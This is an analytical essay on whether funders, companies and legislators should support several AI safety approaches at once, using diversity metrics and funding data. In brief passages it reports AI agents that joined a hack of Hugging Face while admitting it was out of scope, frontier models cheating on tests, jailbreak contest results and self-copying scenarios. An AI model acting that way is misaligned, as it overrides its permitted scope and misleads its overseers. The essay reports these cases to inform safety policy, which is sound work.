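# Keeping rival approaches to AI safety alive when nobody knows which will work

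## What is uncertain, and what the case for variety claims

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People who work on it disagree about how to do that, but funders still have to choose what to support. Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It can put all the money into one research agenda or split it equally among five. When it asks leading researchers which agenda will work, they give contradictory answers.

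People who favour spreading the money fear a monoculture, in which nearly everyone relies on one approach and shares its flaws. Their critics reply that five underfunded agendas may achieve less than one well-funded agenda. Which side is right depends partly on what kind of uncertainty the foundation faces.

### Odds that nobody has

Many decisions involve ordinary risk, where the odds are known. A car insurer gets them from records of past accidents, and a poker player works them out from the rules of the game. An outcome of value U with a 10% chance counts as 0.1 × U, and the decision-maker adds up these terms for each option and picks the option with the largest total. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give these examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is different because there is no set of similar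 past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or how actions lead to them. The Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty, an association of analysts, adds disagreement about which consequences matter most. AI safety involves all four kinds of disagreement.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By a takeover he means that AI systems run things and nobody could stop them,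 according to an account of his Toronto lectures (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues 2025) quotes two estimates from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, one of 10% over twenty years and one of more than 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment might be zero.

These numbers describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. The foundation could still calculate with its own best guess, and in a sense it has to, since any split of the money implies one. But a guess that depends this much on the choice of adviser is a poor basis for putting all the money into one agenda.

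The experts also disagree about what the danger is and what would remove it, which matters more for the grants. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at everything, will pursue the wrong goals. They think only an aggressive policy response can prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, and about power becoming concentrated in a few hands. The remedies conflict because limiting who may build powerful AI, which might contain a superintelligence, also concentrates power. Releasing models openly spreads power but could also let loose the system that MIRI fears.

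Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not the AI goes rogue. He adds that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, all five of the foundation's grants could do harm.

Gerrit Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment has no fixed target, because human values conflict and change. Großmann adds that even well-aligned systems can cause harm through their interactions with each other and with human institutions. MIRI, by contrast, wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment, which assumes that the problem is solvable.

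People disagree about what counts as success. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that are all called "alignment": AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that does not worsen society, and AI that does not take over. For example, training a model to make up fewer facts reduces misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, and a researcher who fears a takeover may object because a more competent model might be better at deceiving its overseers.

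Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic safety concepts, and that those who knew the least about them were the least worried. Better briefing might resolve that part of the disagreement, but probably not the rest. Members of the AI Futures Project have debated Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly, and the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* still disputes six of their theses.

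### Where approaches compete

An approach here means any distinct way of trying to make AI safe. Approaches compete in three places, and different people decide in each.

In research, the rival approaches are agendas. Some researchers train models on human judgements of their answers. Others write principles and use them to generate the training feedback. Others build monitors that check what a model does, before or after it acts. All of them aim to prevent incidents like one Großmann recounts, in which AI agents took part in hacking the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. Foundations, public funders and the research heads of AI companies decide which agendas get paid staff and computing time.

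An AI company's main safety document is its safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its most dangerous rating is "critical". Executives and boards decide what goes into such a framework and who enforces it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in one of its AIs. Days later, according to the campaigner Tolga Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses such thresholds.

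In law, legislators, regulators and courts decide whether to write one set of rules or let several coexist. In the United States, much of the argument is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because Congress could use it to replace the states' various AI rules with a single national set.

### The case for variety

The argument has four premises.

1. Nobody knows which approach will work.
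2. Approaches fail under different conditions, so one may hold where another breaks.
3. Finding out which approach works takes time.
4. An approach that everyone has abandoned is costly to revive.

Therefore funders, companies and legislators should keep several approaches going at once, including some that look second best today.

Disagreement among experts already supports the first premise, and the people closest to the work do not sound confident either. According to Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The foundation also cannot wait for a finished system and check it. Großmann cites proofs that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system will behave as specified on every possible input. These are worst-case results, and he grants that narrow properties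 of restricted systems can be easier to verify, but they rule out a universal test that would show the foundation which of its five agendas had succeeded.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the least secure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from the observation that every alignment technique has failure modes, conditions under which it has a real chance of failing to provide safety. Combining techniques helps only to the extent that their failure modes differ. If five agendas all fail when a model learns to hide its intentions, pursuing all five gives no more protection against that failure than pursuing one. The popular analogy with farming has the same limit. "A monoculture of method is as fragile as a monoculture of crop," according to *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026), but planting five varieties does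 not protect a farmer against a blight that kills all five.

For the third premise, the main constraint is a lack of data. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that there is little evidence about how advanced AI behaves, so researchers should treat their own ignorance as a key variable. It recommends following climate science, which runs many rival models instead of trusting one. Institutions are slow too. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI governance, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI. But this premise can also weaken the case for variety. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a research programme that needs ten years to show results would not help in that scenario.

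Some history supports the fourth premise. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) describes how a technology can become dominant through luck and stay dominant after its flaws become obvious. Early military demand, for example, tied nuclear power to a light water reactor design that suited civilian use less well. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was instead delayed. Researchers had many of its key ideas by the 1980s, but the hardware, software and data to use them at scale arrived only in the 2010s, helped by graphics chips developed for video games. If nobody had kept working on the ideas in between, there would have been less to build on. Nobody knows how far this carries over to safety research, since a neglected theorem can stay in a library without upkeep, but a team that has scattered to other jobs is much harder to reassemble.

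Klinger and colleagues add a benefit the four premises leave out. New ideas often come from combining old ones, as when the Go program AlphaGo joined deep learning to traditional tree search, and a field with one method has little to combine. They also explain why a field may not stay varied on its own. Whoever pays to keep an alternative alive bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. In an economic model they cite, researchers therefore crowd into the dominant technology even when everyone would gain from keeping a second one.

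### Krakovna's portfolio

The researcher Victoria Krakovna made an early version of this argument within AI safety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She reasoned that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew what future AI systems would look like. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but this variety would increase the chance that at least some of the teams were right.

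Most of her post maps the assumptions on which research approaches differ. She spends the most space on how much future AI will resemble present AI. Researchers who expect a close resemblance will run experiments on current systems, while those who don't will derive safety properties from first principles or look for other designs. In 2017, industry researchers tended towards the first approach and MIRI towards the second.

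Her other assumptions concern the solution. Researchers differ on how abstractly to state what people want. A designer might specify "breathable air" directly, but leave a contested idea like "fairness" to a more abstract method. Researchers also differ on whether to define a concept by hand or let the system learn it from people. One project tried to define an AI's impact by breaking the world into about 20 billion variables. Another taught a system to do a backflip from human feedback alone. Finally, they differ on whether a single unified system would be easier to keep safe than one made of many separately trained parts, some of which check others.

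She concluded from this map that a line of research is worth funding if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but it met this criterion because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She also suggested that grantmakers could filter proposals for quality and then choose among the remaining ones by lottery.

It's a good rule for spotting gaps, but the foundation can't use it to decide how much each gap deserves. It also depends on what counts as "reasonable", which the experts disagree about. Her conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a portfolio makes it more likely that somebody is right, but people still have to recognise who that is before they rely on the wrong answer. Her map also covers only research. MIRI, her example of a research bet worth keeping, now argues for halting AI development, so its disagreement with the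 rest of the field is now about law, and a grant portfolio cannot settle that.

### The case against

Deep uncertainty is not by itself a reason for variety. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends robust policies, which do acceptably across many possible futures instead of best in the most likely one. A single policy can be robust. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think transparency requirements, early-warning systems and whistleblower protections each help whichever view of AI is correct. A foundation that found one robust agenda would have little reason to add others that work only in some futures.

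Variety may also spread effort too thinly. Klinger and colleagues note that new technologies have high fixed costs, so the first working version is expensive and later ones are cheap. If an alignment agenda needs a certain number of skilled people and a certain amount of computing before it produces anything, a fifth of those resources may produce nothing. Five small teams may also duplicate each other's groundwork. But concentration causes duplication too. In another model that Klinger and colleagues cite, competing researchers crowd into the most promising areas and diminish each other's results.

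Gordon Worley raises a subtler objection in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2019). He distinguishes rejecting a scheme that would have worked, which delays the benefits of AI, from trusting a scheme that fails, which could be an existential catastrophe. Trying more long shots makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. If reviewers wrongly approve one bad scheme in twenty, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a disastrous approval rises from 5% with one bad scheme to about 23% with five. Worley would rather miss some good schemes. His objection applies most strongly to deploying a scheme, and much less to studying one. The foundation can fund five agendas while a company refuses to rely on any of them without far better evidence.

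Variety causes different problems in law and company practice. Incompatible rules force a company to satisfy several authorities at once, so some of its effort goes into paperwork instead of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor favour having several regulators, even competing ones. Yet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that governance by many decision-makers requires smooth coordination, which the American federal government is not known for. Unclear terms make these problems worse. Jha and colleagues warn that if a law requires "alignment" audits without saying which kind, auditors could test for demographic bias when the worry was AI systems that copy themselves, or the reverse.

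Variety can also give companies an excuse for weak standards. A company that skips expensive tests can present its laxity as one more legitimate approach, which leaves its stricter rivals at a disadvantage. Uncertainty about which tests work best makes that excuse harder to refute. But it is possible to know that some approaches are bad without knowing which is best, and the four premises do not require anyone to tolerate a company that does not test at all.

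### The order of the decisions

A funder first needs to know which kind of problem it faces. Extra attempts help in a best-shot problem, where one success anywhere is enough, but they can hurt in a weakest-link problem, where one failure anywhere harms everyone. The funder then needs to find out how concentrated the field already is and whether its approaches would fail in the same circumstances, because otherwise it can only guess how to divide a budget. Next, it has to decide how long to keep trying options before committing to the one that looks best, which minority approaches to keep alive meanwhile, and when to let them go. Companies have to work out which safety practices they should share and which they should each run their own way. Legislators have to choose between one set of rules and several, and to set a minimum that everyone must meet and may exceed.

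## When variety protects and when it adds risk

Suppose five research teams are each looking for a way to align AI, while five companies are each releasing powerful AI systems. Variety among the teams can protect people, since everyone may benefit if any one team succeeds. Among the companies it can add risk, because a catastrophe caused by any one of them may harm everyone.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described this difference for public goods, which people can use whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people pursue a prize that any of them might win for everybody. The situation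 of the five research teams resembles the best-shot case, and that of the five companies resembles the weakest-link case.

The two rules also give people different reasons to contribute. When the weakest contribution determines the result, anyone who neglects their part also hurts themselves, but when only the best contribution counts, someone who expects to be outdone loses little by giving up. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that communities underprovide best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments. Best-shot research is therefore the most likely to lack funding that a foundation could provide.

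AI companies have less reason to keep their own work safe than this theory suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but that developer's competitors would bear most of the harm. If the industry is only as safe as its least careful company, extra care by the others also adds nothing, so one lax company gives the rest a reason to relax. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

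### One formula for success and failure

Suppose there are n attempts, the first with probability p₁ of success, the second with p₂, and so on. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

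If the foundation backs five independent agendas that each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five rest on the same assumption, and so succeed or fail together, that chance is only 20%.

The same formula gives the chance of at least one failure when each p is a probability of failure. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With ten companies, it is 18%.

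Now suppose the five companies use identical systems and safeguards, so that either all of them fail or none do. The chance of a catastrophe is then 2%. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, making the companies alike removes almost four-fifths of the risk.

That result assumes that copying leaves each company's own risk at 2%, but a regulator might make everyone adopt a bad design. Even then, if the companies' failures would otherwise be independent, the common design could carry a risk of up to 9.6%, nearly five times each company's original risk, and still do no worse than variety.

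*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take an action on their own judgement. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the danger and go ahead, even if all of them mean well.

### If society can survive one failure

Some failures are bad without being fatal. The attack on Hugging Face was one, since the company and everyone else survived it. For harms of that kind, what matters more is how many companies fail at the same time. With five companies at 2% each, the probabilities are:

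| | Independent companies | Identical companies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.6% | 2% |
| At least two fail | 0.38% | 2% |
| All five fail | about 3 in a billion | 2% |

The average number of failures is 0.1 in both columns. Making the companies alike only makes their failures more likely to happen together. If society can recover from one failure but not from two at once, independent companies are about a fifth as dangerous as identical ones.

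So whether a legislator should encourage variety depends on the harm in question. Hospitals that rely on several different AI systems can keep working when one system breaks down, which favours variety. An AI takeover might leave nobody able to recover, which favours having every company use the safest known method.

Preparation can also change which failures society can survive. Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. For instance, they lack explicit plans for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios, including what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. The plans would then be checked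 for gaps and conflicts. If this worked, society could survive more kinds of single failure, and variety among companies would be useful against more of them. Mengesha still thinks prevention is the better investment against existential risk.

Real companies differ from one another, but they are not independent. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. All five models, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This suggests that the two companies share a weakness, though the test cannot show how often their models would fail at the same time. There is little research on the subject. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review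 of research connecting AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on why systems that are safe individually may not be safe together.

### How careful companies become alike

Companies can end up failing together without intending to. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) modeled this with banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. Each bank divides its money among several assets and fails if its losses are too large. Spreading the money makes any one bank less likely to fail, but if all the banks spread it in the same way, a loss that ruins one ruins the rest. The damage to the economy grows faster than the number of failed banks, so the regulator wants the banks to differ even though each has good reason to make the same choice.

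A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two banks can each invest in two assets. Each year, each asset has a 9% chance of a moderate loss and a 1% chance of a severe one, independently of the other asset. A bank with all its money in one asset fails if that asset suffers either kind of loss. A bank that splits its money equally between the two survives one moderate loss but fails if there are two moderate losses or one severe loss.

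If each of two banks puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If both split their money between the two assets, each bank's chance of failing falls to 2.8%, made up of a 1.99% chance that at least one asset has a severe loss and a 0.81% chance that both have moderate losses. But the banks now always fail together, so the chance that both fail and the banking system collapses rises from 1% to 2.8%.

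In this example, the regulator should object to splitting only if losing both banks would be more than ten times as bad for society as losing one. With four such assets, the regulator wouldn't have to choose, because one bank could split its money between the first two and the other bank between the remaining two. Each would still have a 2.8% chance of failing, but the chance of both failing would drop below 0.1%. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways from one another.

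AI companies could face the same dilemma. If they all read the same research and install the same three safeguards, each may become safer, but any attack that gets past all three will work against every company. As in the four-asset solution, each company could instead use several safeguards, some of them different from its rivals'. This works only if there are enough good safeguards, because a company that gives up an excellent one just to be different could easily make things worse.

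### Research, safeguards, deployment and law

Research is the closest of the four to a best-shot problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. Once somebody discovers a good technique, others could use it widely. The paper concludes that people should concentrate resources on key technical challenges. This doesn't settle how many attempts to fund, even when only one needs to succeed. In the foundation's case, a single agenda that received all the money would need a better than 67% chance of working to beat funding all five.

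Safeguards within one system also follow the best-shot pattern. Dung and Mai point out that the failure of one technique makes a catastrophe possible only if no other technique provides safety. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, 0.1% of those actions get past all three. If the safeguards all miss the same actions, 10% get through.

Even a low failure rate adds up, though, because the safeguards have to hold every time. If they fail in 0.1% of attempts, a thousand independent dangerous attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Attackers can make far more attempts than that. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to break models' safeguards, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists about 157,000 successes in 5.7 million attempts. The safeguards failed only 2.8% of the time, but more than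 a quarter of the 4,508 contestants broke them at least once.

When several companies deploy AI systems and a user can choose which one to misuse, safety is a weakest-link problem. In Gray Swan's contest, 0.3% of attempts to break the most secure model succeeded, compared with 11.4% for the least secure. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will use the least secure model. For this reason, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security offers limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems. Improving the least secure model could therefore reduce misuse far more than improving the most secure one.

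Law is harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with less burdensome rules. If a company can do that and still sell its system everywhere, the system's safety depends largely on the weakest law. But trying several sets of rules also helps people discover which ones work. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States improved its safety rules, and those improvements later contributed to international standards. Varied laws are therefore most useful while legislators are still learning and the harm stays local, and most dangerous when the harm crosses borders and companies can choose the easiest rules.

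Some work fits neither pattern because it depends on many contributions adding up, so one brilliant contribution is not enough and one poor one does not ruin it. Blomquist and colleagues describe standards for safety testing as an aggregate effort of this kind, and compare them to the control of ozone-destroying chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part.

### The winning method has to be used

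Research is a best-shot problem only if its results spread. Whoever finds a working method has to share it, and every developer that could cause a catastrophe has to be able to afford it and adopt it. Otherwise the method protects only the companies that use it, and any of the others could still cause a catastrophe.

Some safety work also makes AI more capable, as Nielsen objects, and that makes it harder to share. Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments may keep such methods from rival countries, and that companies may invest less in research if they expect to give away the results. Other methods, such as testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms, are easier to separate from capabilities.

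Another obstacle is that a company in a close race may not accept a safety technique that makes its system perform worse. Dung and Mai say that worse performance is often the main drawback of a safety technique. The forum post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a leading developer that knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because it fears a competitor will build one first. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, its author says that restraint in building more capable AI would remain important even if people successfully automated alignment research.

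These arguments concern what companies might do, and the evidence on what they actually do is mixed. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term. Results also differ widely between companies. In Gray Swan's tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another DeepMind model from the same month, in 18.6%. The tests don't show whether OpenAI has a method that others could copy, but clearly not every developer has matched its result.

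The foundation's five agendas have a 67% chance of producing at least one method that works, but success also depends on adoption. Suppose that five developers must all adopt the method, and that each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that they all do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which lowers the chance of overall success to 40%. If each developer's chance is only 80%, overall success falls to 22%, barely more than a single agenda would offer with guaranteed adoption.

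In the 40% case, adding a sixth agenda as promising as the others would raise the chance of success to 44%. Raising each developer's chance of adopting the method from 90% to 95% would raise it to 52%. If the two cost about the same, the foundation should use its next grant to increase adoption, for example by making the method cheaper to run, before funding more variety.

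## Measuring how concentrated AI safety is

The foundation should find out how varied AI safety research already is before paying for more variety. People who call the field a monoculture may mean that one funder pays for most of the work, or that most researchers study the same thing. Either can be true without the other. For example, one funder could support a hundred projects that all take different approaches.

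### How many, how even, how different

Ecologists count species, economists count firms and energy planners count fuels. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared these fields and found the same three properties of diversity in all of them. Variety is the number of kinds. Balance is how evenly things are spread across those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another.

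Each property is misleading on its own. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but form a less diverse community. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three similar sources.

The "effective number" combines variety and balance. Square each share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

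effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

For funding, the sum of squared shares is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. American competition regulators use the same sum to measure market concentration. If five funders each give a fifth of the money, the chance is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, and the effective number of funders is 5. If one funder gives 80% and the other four give 5% each, the chance is 0.65 and the effective number is about 1.5, meaning the money is as concentrated as if it came from about one and a half equal funders.

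To include disparity, Stirling takes every pair of kinds, multiplies their two shares by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Suppose the distances run from 0 for identical agendas to 1 for completely different ones. Five equally funded agendas, each 0.1 from the others, score 0.04. Two equally funded agendas that are 1 apart score 0.25, which makes them about six times as diverse on this measure.

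People have to choose the distances between approaches, and they will disagree. Stirling suggests that each side calculate the score with its own distances and see where the results differ. He also warns that diversity usually involves a trade-off, because diversifying on purpose means choosing options that looked worse on their own merits. A low diversity score therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

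### Who pays

The most useful public figures on grants come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026, published by Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. The bulletin lists thirteen funders, with what each gave in 2025 and will probably give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
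| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.85** | **3.0** |

In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied almost three-quarters of the money, leaving the field as concentrated as if it had fewer than two equal-sized funders. Forecasts for 2026 show less concentration, though Coefficient would still give more than everyone else combined. It also has more than half of the staff who work on these grants. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 full-time posts, 75 of them at Coefficient, which is as concentrated as if 3.1 funders had equal numbers of staff.

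A longer list of funders would hardly change the result. Manifund also runs a database, Trace, that covered more than 700 funders at its launch, according to *Announcing Trace*. But if the 2025 figures included another hundred funders who each gave $100,000, the effective number of funders would rise only from 1.85 to 1.92.

The 2026 figures contain a lot of guesswork. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the 2026 grants that Manifund could identify by November came to about $527 million, some of it spread over two years. If Coefficient gave only that much to AI safety, its share would be 38% and the effective number 4.7. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI grants. If its $250 million was never paid out and Coefficient gave the full billion to AI safety, the effective number would be 2.4. Forecasts for the smaller funds have also changed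 quickly. In July, the first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast about $20 million from the new fund Lightcone Commons, and by November the forecast had risen to $45 million.

Some of the money also appears twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own, and another fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks this double counting makes little difference overall. Other rows include work outside AI. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money at 86%.

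### Several funds, one fortune

Counting funds makes the field look more varied than it is, because different funds can draw on the same donor. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2026, Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn was the other main donor to the latter two funds.

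Regrouping the 2026 money by donor puts Moskovitz and Tuna at about 56% of it and lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.9. The change is small only because Coefficient was already so large. It matters more to a grantee looking for an alternative to Coefficient, since nearly half of that main round came from the same fortune as Coefficient's grants.

Whether this matters depends on what the foundation is worried about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own part-time recommenders, so it may well back a project that Coefficient's staff turned down. The fund therefore offers some protection against the staff's blind spots, but much less against Moskovitz losing money or interest. The judges also overlap somewhat. For example, the head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

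New donors could bring a different kind of dependence, on the price of AI shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth of that each year would give charities of all kinds $37 billion. But the forecast depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares, and on those shares keeping their value. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI. Fifty new foundations funded by those shares would greatly raise the effective number, but a crash could still hit all of them at once.

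This is mostly a problem for the future. The OpenAI Foundation is the only funder in the table whose money clearly depends on an AI company's value, and it makes up 13% of the 2026 total. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants independent of those companies.

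Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the test should instead be how heavily grantees rely on one funder, and whether anyone else could become their majority funder if it withdrew. Lewars advises donors and runs his own fund, so he would benefit if donors spread their money around, as he acknowledges. His test is still better than counting funders. It requires the accounts of individual grantees, which a table of funders' totals doesn't include.

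### What researchers work on

Research topics are more evenly spread than the money. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 papers on AI safety and assigned each to one of 19 main topics.

Three topics made up 72% of the papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, had 422, and alignment training had 398. The effective number of topics is 4.9, well short of 19. Still, the field is not a monoculture, because the largest topic has only about a third of the papers.

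The bottom of the list is more worrying because it includes some of the dangers that people cite most often when they argue for the field's importance. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control (getting useful work out of an AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers) and one on biological risk. Together these make up 1.3% of the total.

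A different approach ranks first when people are counted. In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 agendas and estimated how many full-time posts many of them had. The largest was "iterative alignment", in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve its output. Arb Research estimated that it had more than 500 posts "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn raw models into products. It estimated 5 to 50 posts for control, three for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned, and one to five for a project to work out how the brain produces social instincts.

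These estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 500 and three. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the figures cannot be added up to calculate each agenda's share. Coefficient Giving paid for the review.

There is also a split between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who had written papers with whom, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. (The overall figure is higher than either because a link between the camps counts against both of them, but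 only once in the total.)

The divide between safety and ethics is real, but less clean than 83% suggests: Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of the authors in their network had used keywords from both fields. They also stress how few people connect the two camps, since 88.1% of the shortest paths between them pass through 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the divide.

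Their study shows that two communities can add to a field's diversity without getting much from each other, though it cannot show whether safety research is itself varied. Stirling's formula would give the field a higher diversity score for the distance between the two communities. But the benefit that Klinger and colleagues describe, new ideas from combining old ones, requires people to work across both.

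### Labels can mislead in both directions

The effective number depends heavily on who drew up the categories. Silva and Oduro treat interpretability as one topic, while Arb Research divides similar work into 14 agendas. If the 761 interpretability papers were spread evenly over 14 topics, the effective number would rise from 4.9 to 11.0 without anyone changing their research. Merging Silva and Oduro's 19 topics into their seven broader groups lowers it to 4.1.

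The definition of safety matters just as much. Unlike Silva and Oduro, Roytburg and Miller included general work on making models reliable. They counted 2,874 papers as purely about safety, about 700 more than Silva and Oduro counted at a largely overlapping set of conferences.

Splitting can also hide similarity. Arb Research tags most agendas with a general approach and with how difficult a version of the alignment problem they are meant to handle. Suppose the foundation divides its money equally among these five:

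- iterative alignment
- filters that block harmful outputs
- monitoring of a model's written reasoning
- removal of dangerous material from training data
- written specifications of how a model should behave

The effective number is 5, but all five have the same two tags, "engineering" and "average case", so if distance depended only on those tags, Stirling's D would be zero. Splitting the money between iterative alignment and agent foundations, a theoretical agenda aimed at the worst case, would give an effective number of only 2 but a D of 0.25.

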